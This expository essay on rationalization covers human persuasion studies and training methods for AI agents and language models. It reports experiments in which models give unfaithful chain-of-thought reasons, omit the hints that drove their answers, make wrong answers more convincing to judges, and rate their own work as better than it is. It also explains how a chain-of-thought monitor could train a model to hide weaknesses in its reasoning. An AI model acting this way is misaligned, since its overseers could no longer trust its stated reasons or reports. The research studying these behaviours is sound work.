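The best evidence for a benefit outside the laboratory concerns popularity. Scientific American describes a study in which von Hippel and colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers attributed this difference to sport mattering more to teenage boys. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or better results in sport or schoolwork. This counts against the idea that overconfidence helps people by keeping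 them motivated, although Bénabou and Tirole would expect it to help only people with weak willpower, and only with certain tasks.

### Strategy or side effect?

Debaters could have come to believe their side because believing it makes them more persuasive, or because they had just spent 15 minutes thinking of arguments for it. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. They say they can't determine from their study whether self-persuasion is a strategy for persuading others or a by-product of preparing to argue.

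Several findings favour the view that self-persuasion is a by-product rather than an adaptation. Everyone at a debating competition knows that sides are assigned at random, so debaters have no insincerity to hide. The judges also know that debaters persuade themselves. When researchers asked judges at two of the competitions to predict the effect, the judges somewhat overestimated it for factual beliefs and were almost exactly right about confidence. Spamann cites research by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which people stayed biased after they had given up their role and no longer had any reason to be biased. Babcock and colleagues found in 1997 that the bias disappeared when people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, as one would expect if people are biased mainly because they have thought about only one side.

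Defenders of von Hippel and Trivers can reply that a tendency evolved for ordinary arguments would also operate in a debating hall. They can point to the Munich interviews, where contestants had no assigned case to prepare. But a contestant who expects to be questioned about his performance may well start recalling the problems he solved easily.

All these experiments show how an incentive to persuade affects people's beliefs now. They can't show that people evolved to respond this way, because people could also learn to. For example, confident people tend to do well in interviews, so someone whose confidence has often been rewarded may become more confident whenever he expects one. The experiments do rule out the possibility that people persuade themselves only because they are paid to believe their case. In Munich and at the debates, people earned money for accurate beliefs, so persuading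 themselves cost them a little.

The results are also hard to explain with Cushman's theory. When organisers assign sides at random, a debater can learn nothing from the fact that she is arguing for hers. She may learn something from the arguments she finds, but only if she takes into account that she looked for arguments on just one side.

A better test of the strategic theory would vary how easily listeners can detect insincerity. If people deceive themselves to avoid seeming insincere, they should do it more before a face-to-face meeting than before writing an anonymous essay. The effect was larger in the Munich interviews (0.31 standard deviations) than in Soldà and colleagues' written task (0.11), but the experiments differed in so many other ways that this is weak evidence for the theory.

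### Choosing what is easy to defend

The need to justify a choice also affects what people choose, as Mercier and Sperber predict. In 1989 Itamar Simonson found that people who expected to justify their product choice were more likely to pick a compromise, such as a mid-priced camera between a cheap one and an expensive one. They were also more likely to pick an option that was clearly better than a similar one on the list.

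Both choices are easy to explain, but they can make people inconsistent. Suppose a shopper prefers the cheap camera to the mid-priced one, but switches when the shop adds an expensive camera that she doesn't want. She can now say that her choice is neither the cheapest nor the most expensive, but the camera she buys is no better than it was before. Unless she learned something from the wider range about what cameras are worth, at least one of her two choices must be wrong for her, though the experiment doesn't show which.

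What counts as a good reason depends on the audience. Donnel Briley, Michael Morris and Simonson reported in 2000 that East Asian participants were more likely than North Americans to choose compromises, but only when they had to give reasons. This suggests that the need to explain themselves led people to look for principles their own culture respects and choose accordingly, rather than simply describe tastes they already had.

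Having to justify oneself doesn't always make decisions worse, as Tetlock's experiments on first impressions showed. Expecting an audience seems to make people look for reasons, which helps when the answer that is easiest to defend is also the right one. For example, a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to colleagues may recheck the test results. But fear of a complaint may lead a doctor to order a scan the patient doesn't need.

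In the experiments that Altay and Mercier cite, people rationalize more in public than in private, but they might do so only for show, without believing what they say. The persuasion experiments make that less likely, because participants reported their beliefs in private and could lose money by exaggerating. But those participants also knew that they would soon face an audience, or had just faced one. Researchers could test whether the audience matters by asking some people to prepare a case that they will present and others to prepare the same case without presenting it. If both groups come to believe the case equally, one-sided thinking is enough to explain the change in belief.

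## Algorithms and simulations that show the three pressures in artificial learners

Artificial learners are easier to interpret than the people in these experiments, because engineers choose the reward and know which part of a program learns from which. Studying these learners can show whether each proposed benefit is real and what a learner needs to get it, though it can't reveal why people rationalize.

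### Planning and habit as each other's teachers

Richard Sutton designed Dyna, one of the methods Cushman cites, around 1990. A Dyna agent has a policy, in effect its habits, and a model that predicts what each action will lead to. It updates both from real experience. Between real actions, it tries out actions in the model and updates its habits from the simulated results as if they were real.

Suppose a robot finds a charger at the end of a corridor ten steps long, and each rewarding step strengthens only the step before it. If the robot learns only from real steps, it needs ten trips before the reward affects its first step. If it also has a model of the corridor, it can simulate the steps after one trip and strengthen all ten before the next. But if someone has locked a door in the meantime, the robot will strengthen a route that no longer works until it reaches the door and corrects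 the model.

In Dyna, planning trains habit, as it does for Cushman's skier. Rationalization is supposed to move information the other way. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, does both. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that looks at a position and immediately gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search then explores many continuations, concentrating on moves the network favours, and produces better probabilities. The program chooses its moves from these. It then adjusts the network to reduce

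(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and p(a) is the probability from the network. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small. The first part shrinks as the predictions improve, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The improved network then guides later searches.

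After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured how much the quick policy contributes. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and trained a network to copy a search program's choices in about 400,000 positions. Playing without lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. The same search guided by the network beat the unguided version in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but this hardly mattered, since an unguided search run for twice as long won only 56% of games against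 the original.

This result bears on Berthelette and Kalbach's objection that a habit formed by deliberate choice contains nothing new to its owner. The Hex network learned only from planning, yet it made planning much better. Each search starts afresh from one position, but the network combines the results of searches from hundreds of thousands of positions. A chess player's habits could likewise hold more than she can work out at the board, even if she learned them only from moves she had reasoned out.

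The network doesn't pass on its information by rationalizing, however. In the guided search, each move gets a bonus of

w p(a) / (n(a) + 1)

where n(a) is how often the search has tried the move and w is a constant, which Anthony and colleagues set at 100. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 50 before the search has tried it, 0.5 after 99 tries and 0.005 after 9,999. The network therefore has a large influence on where the search begins and almost none once the search has evidence of its own. Someone who rationalizes takes the act as settled and changes her estimate of its value to fit.

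Cushman left open how a mind should decide which of two conflicting systems to correct. The bonus is one workable answer, since it reduces the influence of habit as evidence from planning accumulates. It suits games because a program can simulate a move thousands of times. A woman wondering whether a fish is safe can't do that, so she has more reason to keep relying on habit. Programs that work with language may be better placed than she is, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same loop of search and quick policy to their reasoning.

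### Reasons written to fit a known answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a language model using a step that closely resembles rationalization. They began with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and a collection of questions with known answers. They showed the model a few worked examples, had it write reasons and an answer for each question, and kept the reasons that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasons that led there, which they called "rationalization". They then removed the hints and trained the original model on both sets of reasons, as though it had thought of them all unaided. They repeated the process with the improved model.

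Without the extra step, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer, so it eventually stops improving. Adding the step raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the step supplied just 0.5% of the training questions there. The effect was most visible in addition, where one round of training with the step raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without the step, the model generally had to master shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones.

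Zelikman and colleagues checked the model's answers but not its reasons, and some of the reasons were bad. For example, the model sometimes wrote that the question implied the answer without explaining why. A guess on a five-option test is right a fifth of the time, so answers with bad reasons often pass the check.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn well from reasoning written to reach a known answer. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems unaided. They also gave it the answers to the same problems and asked for reasoning that led to each one. They kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained one copy of the model on each set of reasoning.

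The copy trained on unaided reasoning scored 95.1% on a standard maths test, about the same as before training. The copy trained on reasoning written towards the answer scored 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%. The second copy had learned to state an answer early, even though it was no longer given one. On about 7% of the problems in the standard test, it wrote at length without finishing.

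Access to the answer did little harm by itself. When Lee and colleagues left the answer in view but dropped the request to argue towards it, the loss in accuracy shrank from 16.2 points to about one. Most of the loss came from reasoning that stated the answer near the start. Deleting just the line that first stated it, and training on the rest, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The harm didn't appear on multiple-choice tests, where the model can pick an option without deriving anything. That may be part of why Zelikman and colleagues saw a clear gain on CommonsenseQA. Another likely reason is that GPT-J failed so many questions that even poor justifications for the answers taught it something. Lee and colleagues also tried a version of STaR's method, in which the model saw the answer only to problems it had failed. Compared with leaving those problems out, this lowered Qwen3-8B's score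 by 4.0 points and a weaker model's by 1.5 points.

These results suggest that Cushman's account depends on how people look for reasons. A tennis player who knows that rushing the net works can try to work out why from scratch, or she can build a case for it. Both explanations will reach the correct conclusion, but if people resemble Qwen3-8B, only working out why from scratch will help her against a new opponent. The comparison is only suggestive, because people don't learn by copying thousands of their own explanations word for word.

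### Can a model learn from a copy that knows the answer?

Researchers have tried to keep the benefit of showing a model the answer while avoiding the damage. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 50 hard questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed eight times each. After they gave the model the answers, another AI system judged the model's reasoning on more than half of the questions to be coherent and free of any sign that the answer had been known. The researchers had instructed the model to write as if discovering the answer for the first time and never to hint that it had already seen the answer.

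Lin and colleagues rewarded this reasoning only if it made the right answer more likely than the model's unaided reasoning did, and they also kept training the model on questions without answers. The trained model averaged 44.8% across six tests, compared with 43.5% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried. So a model can gain a little from working backwards. Lee and colleagues' models may have done worse because they were already strong, copied every piece of reasoning that ended correctly whether or not it helped, or had no further practice without the answer.

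In a related approach called self-distillation, one copy of the model attempts a problem unaided, and a second copy that can see a solution gives its own probabilities for each next word of the attempt. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested two well-known versions in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* One had seemed to improve programming greatly, but its inventors had tested it on the same problems they used for training. On new problems, accuracy in three models fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

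In the other version, the solution hardly affected what the second copy taught. Unlike the first, that copy was also set to write out long reasoning before it answered, and this accounted for much more of the improvement than the solution did. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) likewise found that such a teacher helped whether or not it had the solution. Knowing the correct conclusion is apparently less help in learning to argue well than it might seem.

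### Answers that nobody has checked

All these methods start from an answer that someone has checked, whereas a person who rationalizes starts from an act that nobody has. Lin and colleagues use a formula that shows how much this matters:

P(z | x, y) = P(y | x, z) P(z | x) / P(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and z is the reasons. This is Bayes' rule again, with reasons replacing Cushman's beliefs and desires, and an answer replacing the act.

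Suppose a model reasons soundly about a certain kind of yes-or-no question only 10% of the time. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning gives it 10% of the time. If the model starts from the right answer and finds reasons in proportion to the formula, the sound kind makes up 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, and training on these reasons should help a lot. The same formula applies if it starts from the wrong answer, but the sound kind then makes up only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1%, and training will make the model worse.

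We can use the same numbers to calculate how reliable the starting points have to be. If a fraction q of them are right, the sound share of the reasons averages 0.50q + 0.01(1 − q), which exceeds the original 10% when q is above about 0.18. The model's own reasoning also reaches the right answer 18% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The two figures match because a model that only explains its own typical answers produces the same share of sound reasons as it did originally.

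So a learner gains from explaining its acts if they are right more often than its own reasoning. In Cushman's account, selection, culture and reward serve the same function as STaR's answer key. The Fijian mother easily meets this condition if she knows nothing about fish toxins. The Weinbergs' young worker, who copies his colleagues' saving but lacks their pensions, probably doesn't meet it.

Some methods for training language models also work without an answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggested having the model answer a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) notes that some versions of self-distillation now do this. If a model is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time, so training it to explain the majority answer should help. If it is right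 18% of the time, the majority is right only 9% of the time, and the model will learn to argue better for its usual mistake. A person who trusts a custom because everyone follows it runs the same risk.

### Rewards for convincing a judge

For many questions there is no answer key, and engineers instead train language models on the approval of a judge, who may be a person or another AI system. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then

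R = p a + (1 − p) b

where p is the chance that the model's answer is right, a is the chance that the judge approves a right answer, and b is the chance that the judge approves a wrong one. Training can raise the reward by increasing any of the three. Raising p makes the model more accurate. Raising a means explaining right answers more clearly, as the woman did when she told her neighbour about the dead goat above the well. Raising b means giving more convincing reasons for wrong answers.

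Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its right answers win approval 90% of the time and its wrong answers 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.66, counting each approval as 1. If the model becomes right 70% of the time, the reward rises to 0.72. The reward rises by the same amount if the model stays at 60% but its wrong answers win approval 45% of the time. Training favours whichever change is easier to make. On a hard question, winning approval for wrong answers may be much easier than being right more often.

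Persuasiveness also weakens the incentive to be right. An extra 0.1 of accuracy is worth 0.1(a − b), which is 0.06 at first but only 0.045 after b has risen to 0.45. If b reached 0.9, the same as a, a more accurate model would earn nothing extra. A judge who can run a program or look up the answer keeps b close to zero, so the model has little to gain from making mistakes sound good. Mercier and Sperber's theory likewise relies on demanding listeners.

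Judges of reasoning are not always reliable. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations of correct answers, and they were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to ones written by humans. Zelikman and colleagues thought this showed how hard it is to collect good explanations from people, not that the model reasoned as well as a person. They had not trained the model to please anyone, but using these rankings as a reward would have reinforced whatever made its explanations appealing.

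This reward explains why a model would give convincing reasons but not why it would believe them. The judge sees only the text, so a model that could tell its reasons were weak would earn as much as one that couldn't. Von Hippel and Trivers's argument for self-deception applies only if the judge can detect insincerity. The judge could do so if it also read the model's chain of thought and approved less often when it found a remark such as "this argument is weak, but it will do". Training would then favour chains of thought without such remarks. The reward would be the same whether the model left them out because its arguments had improved, because it had stopped looking for weaknesses, or because it still registered the weaknesses without writing them down.

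Some training methods use the model's own probabilities to score its reasoning. Lin and colleagues score a piece of reasoning by the probability the model gives to the reference answer after reading that reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar score for questions on which nobody can check the model's own answers, and counts only the improvement over the model's probability without any reasoning. In the simplest case, reasoning that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.3. The reward measures how far the model has persuaded itself of the reference answer, which is true if the reference is good. If engineers replaced the reference with whatever the model had already said or done, the same formula would reward the model for producing reasoning that supports its past behaviour.

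### Agents that keep to a plan by rule

Researchers have also tested how much an agent benefits from not reconsidering its plans. Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on his theory of plans, built a simulated world to study this with Marc Ringuette. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990), an agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while holes appear and disappear. The agent can ignore any new opportunity that doesn't fit its current plan unless it seems important enough to consider. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way to decide when to reconsider a plan would depend largely on the environment, so they made both the agent and the world adjustable.

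*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simpler version in which the agent only had to reach the holes. It compared bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent so much time planning. When it changed quickly and planning took little time, the cautious agents did better because they noticed new holes and stopped heading for ones that had disappeared. The advantage of being bold grew as planning took longer.

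Whether a bold or a cautious agent does better depends on how long planning takes and how often holes vanish. Suppose each hole is eight steps away, and half of the holes vanish after the agent has taken four steps. A bold agent plans once per trip and walks the last four steps for nothing on half of its trips, so it wastes two steps per trip on average. A cautious agent wastes no steps but plans before each one. It makes eight plans on a full trip and four on a short one, or six on average, which is five more than the bold agent. If a plan takes as long as 0.1 steps, the five extra plans take as long as 0.5 steps, and the cautious agent does better. If a plan takes as long as one step, they take as long as five steps, and the bold agent does better. The agents do equally well when a plan takes as long as 0.4 steps. If only a tenth of the holes vanish, the bold agent wastes just 0.4 steps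 per trip, and the cautious agent does better only if a plan takes less time than about 0.06 steps.

An agent can also be partly bold and partly cautious, keeping to its plan until something relevant happens, such as its hole disappearing, and only then planning again. This avoids most of the drawbacks of both strategies, provided the agent can notice such events with little effort. Morton and Paul's physics student, who doesn't give up over one bad exam, does something similar.

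These simulations support the claim that agents often do better if they don't keep reopening settled questions, but not the further claim that biased beliefs help. A bold agent heading for a hole follows a rule about when to plan. It doesn't raise its estimate of that hole's value or lower its estimates for the others, so its beliefs can stay accurate.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, overconfidence is useful because it counteracts the temptation that comes from giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. Reinforcement learners usually don't face this temptation, because engineers have them discount the future by the same factor at every step. A plan that is best on Friday is still best on Monday unless the agent learns something new, so there is no weakness of will for a false belief to correct.

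A learner could still acquire such a belief, because training that rewards only the score doesn't distinguish a rule from a bias. Suppose every hole is worth 10 points, and changing targets often lowers the score. An engineer could have the agent switch only when another hole is worth at least 3 points more. A learned agent might instead value whichever hole it is heading for at 13. The two agents would behave alike in the Tileworld and earn the same score, but they would differ once the learned agent used that value for something else, such as telling a second agent which hole was worth going to.

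## Experiments on language models that justify their answers

Language models usually explain their answers, unlike the agents in the Tileworld, which never explain why they head for a particular hole. Researchers can therefore change what leads a model to an answer and check whether the reasons it gives change too.

Suppose a woman asks a model whether to take $100 today or $150 in a year. It recommends the $100, and writes that prices may rise and that she may need the money sooner. These reasons may leave out what caused the answer. For example, she may have mentioned that her brother would choose the $100, and the model would have recommended waiting if she hadn't. The reasoning may also be slanted, if the model focuses on inflation and ignores the extra $50 because its training favoured quick rewards. Or the model's preference may have changed, so that after defending the $100 it favours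 quick rewards in later conversations.

Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that a model can write an accurate record of slanted reasoning, or a careful argument that played no part in its answer. Neither requires the model's preferences to change, whereas Cushman's theory does require a change in preferences, because he thinks people carry their rationalizations into later decisions.

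### Leaving out a hint

Researchers need to know what caused a model's answer to tell whether its stated reasons omit that cause. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) supplied a cause themselves. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions about science, algebra and everyday life, once without a hint and once with a hint towards each possible answer. Some hints claimed that an expert favoured the answer. Others marked the answer as correct in data attached to the question. The rest made it look as if the model had already given that answer, and asked the model to explain its reasoning.

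Mirtaheri and Belkin compared each response to a question containing a hint with the model's answer to the same question without the hint, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it gave the hinted answer both times, and "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite the hint.

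When the models switched answers, they rarely switched to anything other than the hinted answer. If they were switching just because the wording had changed, only about a third of the switches on a four-option question would be to the hinted answer.

Many of the motivated responses never mentioned the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin set aside most of those that did, then trained probes, small programs that predict something about a model from the activity inside its network. One set of probes was trained to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one response of each kind, these probes ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, questions and hints. Guessing would give 50%. The early probes distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, another language model,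 did by reading the finished reasoning. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

The models may settle on the hinted answer at the start and then write reasoning to justify it. Alternatively, the probes may be detecting uncertainty. A hint is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is uncertain, so a probe could predict the switch before it is determined. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation, since it found that written reasoning was less likely to reflect the real basis of an answer when the model's initial belief was weak.

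Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which answer the hint had favoured at successive points in the reasoning. When Qwen-3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell in the middle to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. This pattern suggests that the model takes in the hint, works on the question, and returns to the hint just before answering.

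However, probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model's answer went against it. The curve therefore shows that information about the hint is available when the model answers, but not that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers would have to remove the information from the network and see whether the answer changed.

Following a hint can also be reasonable. An expert's opinion is a good reason to reconsider an answer, whereas Dana's wish to keep the $20 has no bearing on whether she is entitled to it. A model that switches its answer because of an expert's opinion may be sensible, and its only fault is that it gives other reasons. Some training methods teach models to leave out the hint. Zelikman and colleagues gave a model the answer as a hint, had it write reasons for that answer, and then removed the hint before training the model on those reasons.

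*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an older test that doesn't need a hint. Researchers cut off a model's chain of thought partway through and ask for its answer. If the answer matches the one it gives after its full reasoning, the model had probably reached its conclusion by the cutoff. But reasons that come after a conclusion can still be sound. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can still work it out correctly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning on questions where their initial belief was strong. A test that looks for unchanged answers may therefore pick out questions that are easy for the model.

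How much a model's written reasons reveal about its answer also depends on whether it needed to write them to reach that answer. Howe and Carroll note that models can complete most tasks without a chain of thought. If a model can answer without writing anything, its written reasons may leave out what determined the answer.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Models also justify answers that nobody has hinted at. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers no to both must be wrong about one of them, but it usually gives a plausible argument each time.

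For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. One response explained that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and one response argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

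Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other. The model also had to favour either yes or no on questions of that type, and to do worse on the question where the favoured answer was wrong. These conditions exclude most cases of simple ignorance, because a model that guessed would do about equally well on both questions.

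GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.49% of pairs, the highest rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at some length before answering, met them on only two pairs, or 0.04%. Models that reason at length generally did better, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much larger allowance for reasoning, because it made up grounds for a yes or no where it had previously declined to answer. An earlier version of the study reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more pairs with ambiguous wording.

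Inconsistent memory could explain some of the remaining cases. A model might recall that a film came out in 1994 when asked whether it is older than another film, but recall 1997 when the question is reversed, and reason honestly from each date. Among the models with enough cases to compare, the model changed its facts but not its argument in a median of 52% of the contradictory pairs. Inconsistent memory can't explain the median of 18% in which the model used the same facts but switched its argument, as Gemini did with the river. If that 18% applied to GPT-4o-mini, it would have switched arguments this way on about 2.4% of all pairs.

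Arcuschin and colleagues think the changed facts are often rationalization too, because a model will state a fact correctly when answering one question and incorrectly when answering its reverse. They also found that the network's internal activity partly reflected the lean towards yes or no before any reasoning began.

This is evidence of slanted reasoning where the slant has no obvious use, since nobody benefits when a model denies both that the river is south of the salt flat and that the salt flat is south of the river. The slant doesn't seem to require training on human approval either. A version of Llama without such training contradicted itself on 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for a similar version trained to follow instructions. The pattern fits the by-product view, on which a system that can argue for anything will argue for whatever answer it is inclined to give. But a lean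 towards "no" is much simpler than a person's wish to think well of himself, so the pattern only partly resembles human motivated reasoning.

The same researchers looked for bad steps in correct answers to university-level math competition problems. One problem was to find the whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried only one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, before claiming that a "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

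This resembles the experiment in which people rejected their own arguments after Trouche and colleagues attributed them to a stranger. However, the model's task changed from finding an answer in the first conversation to saying whether a step was obviously wrong in the second. It might have caught the mistake in the first conversation too if someone had asked.

### Reasoning against written principles

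Howe and Carroll tested what happens when a model's training favours one answer and its instructions favour another. They used reinforcement learning to train the small model Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In two others, the model recommended either a safe option or a risky one, and they rewarded caution in one and risk-taking in the other. The last two settings involved a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and again they rewarded opposite answers.

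In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and Howe and Carroll trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. After ten rounds, it usually earned close to the maximum reward. They then gave it about 60 new questions in each setting, along with written principles opposed to the behaviour they had rewarded. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate rewards received principles that favoured long-term benefit.

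Over the ten rounds, the model followed the principles less and less but argued more often that it was following them. In one response, it chose a smaller immediate reward and wrote that it "may not even need it in a year", playing down a principle about creating value. In another, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would anger people and so help bring about social change. The slanted reasoning appeared whether Howe and Carroll had rewarded caution or risk, so it doesn't depend on the model having learned to do something dangerous.

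Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the reasoning on a scale from 1, for fully genuine, to 5, for fully motivated. To check these judgements, one of the authors rated 50 of the responses on the same scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. Howe and Carroll also divided the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5) and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

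κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is how often the two raters agreed and e is how often they would have agreed by chance. The result was 0.802. If e were 50%, the raters would have agreed about 90% of the time. That is good agreement, but the human rater knew what the study was looking for, and all 50 responses came from one round of training in one setting.

The reasons could also mislead a reader. A small model that recognised a violation of the principles when shown only the answer sometimes approved the same answer after reading the reasons, though a stronger model rarely did.

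Part of the effect may come from the instructions. In four of the five settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model to write its own answer before it went through the principles. Anyone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to interpret the principles in its favour. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on, and gave more slanted reasons. They ran each experiment only once, with one small model, and every training example conflicted with the later principles. A developer's training data would conflict with its written instructions much less often.

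The results are more useful for distinguishing between explanations of rationalization than for estimating how common it is. Howe and Carroll rewarded the model for its answers and for using the right format, not for persuasive reasons, and the model never saw the principles during training. It seems to have combined a newly rewarded habit with an existing ability to argue, much as Byrnes and Wentworth suppose people do. Defenders of the persuasion account can reply that this ability may itself have come from earlier training, in which the model's developer trained it to give responses that people preferred.

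Rewarding approval can produce misleading reasons more directly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them. In the formula for a judge's reward, this means that b, the chance that the judge approves a wrong answer, rises. The two experiments suggest that a model can produce slanted reasoning without being rewarded for persuasion, but that such a reward can make its reasoning more effective at misleading people.

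The reward changed what Howe and Carroll's model preferred, and the model's reasons followed. To learn whether the reasons strengthened the new preference, researchers would have to train two copies of the model on the same answers, one with the reasons and one without, and compare their later choices.

### Keeping an earlier answer

Researchers have always had trouble separating the effect of making a choice from the preferences behind it in experiments on people. They can do this more cleanly with a language model, because they can delete its choice from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude, then asked again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer,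 and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with a row of x's.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the first answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it by about 0.21. Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply here because the first answer is equally good evidence of the model's knowledge whether it is hidden or visible, so only showing it can explain the difference.

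Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was merely copying the displayed answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so it was evidently still processing the question. In the latitude task, they also told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect of seeing the answer then disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

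This is nearly the opposite of how a model should update its confidence. Suppose a model is 75% sure of an answer. Its having given that answer a moment ago is not new evidence, so it should stay at 75%. If a second model that is right 75% of the time independently gives the same answer, the first should become 90% sure, because the two are nine times as likely to both be right (0.75 × 0.75) as to both be wrong (0.25 × 0.25). Real models share much of their training data, so the second model's agreement should raise confidence by less than this, but still by more than the first model's own earlier answer.

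Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When the supposed adviser disagreed with a hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it less often, but after allowing for the boost from seeing its own answer, it still gave disagreement about twice the proper weight. This overweighting is hard to reconcile with a tendency whose purpose is to protect settled decisions. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes models too ready to defer.

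Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar bias in how models judge their own work. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as writing computer code and handling email. Each model rated an action either in the conversation where it had taken the action or in a fresh conversation where a user presented it. Models often rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, ratings given in a fresh conversation ranked a correct piece of code above an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in the response after the one containing the code, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. The bias raised the ratings of incorrect code most.

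Letting one of the models reason more before giving a rating did not consistently reduce the bias. When the code appeared in the user's message, labelling it as the model's own or as another's usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier response and the model had actually written it. The bias often vanished when researchers put another model's code in the same place.

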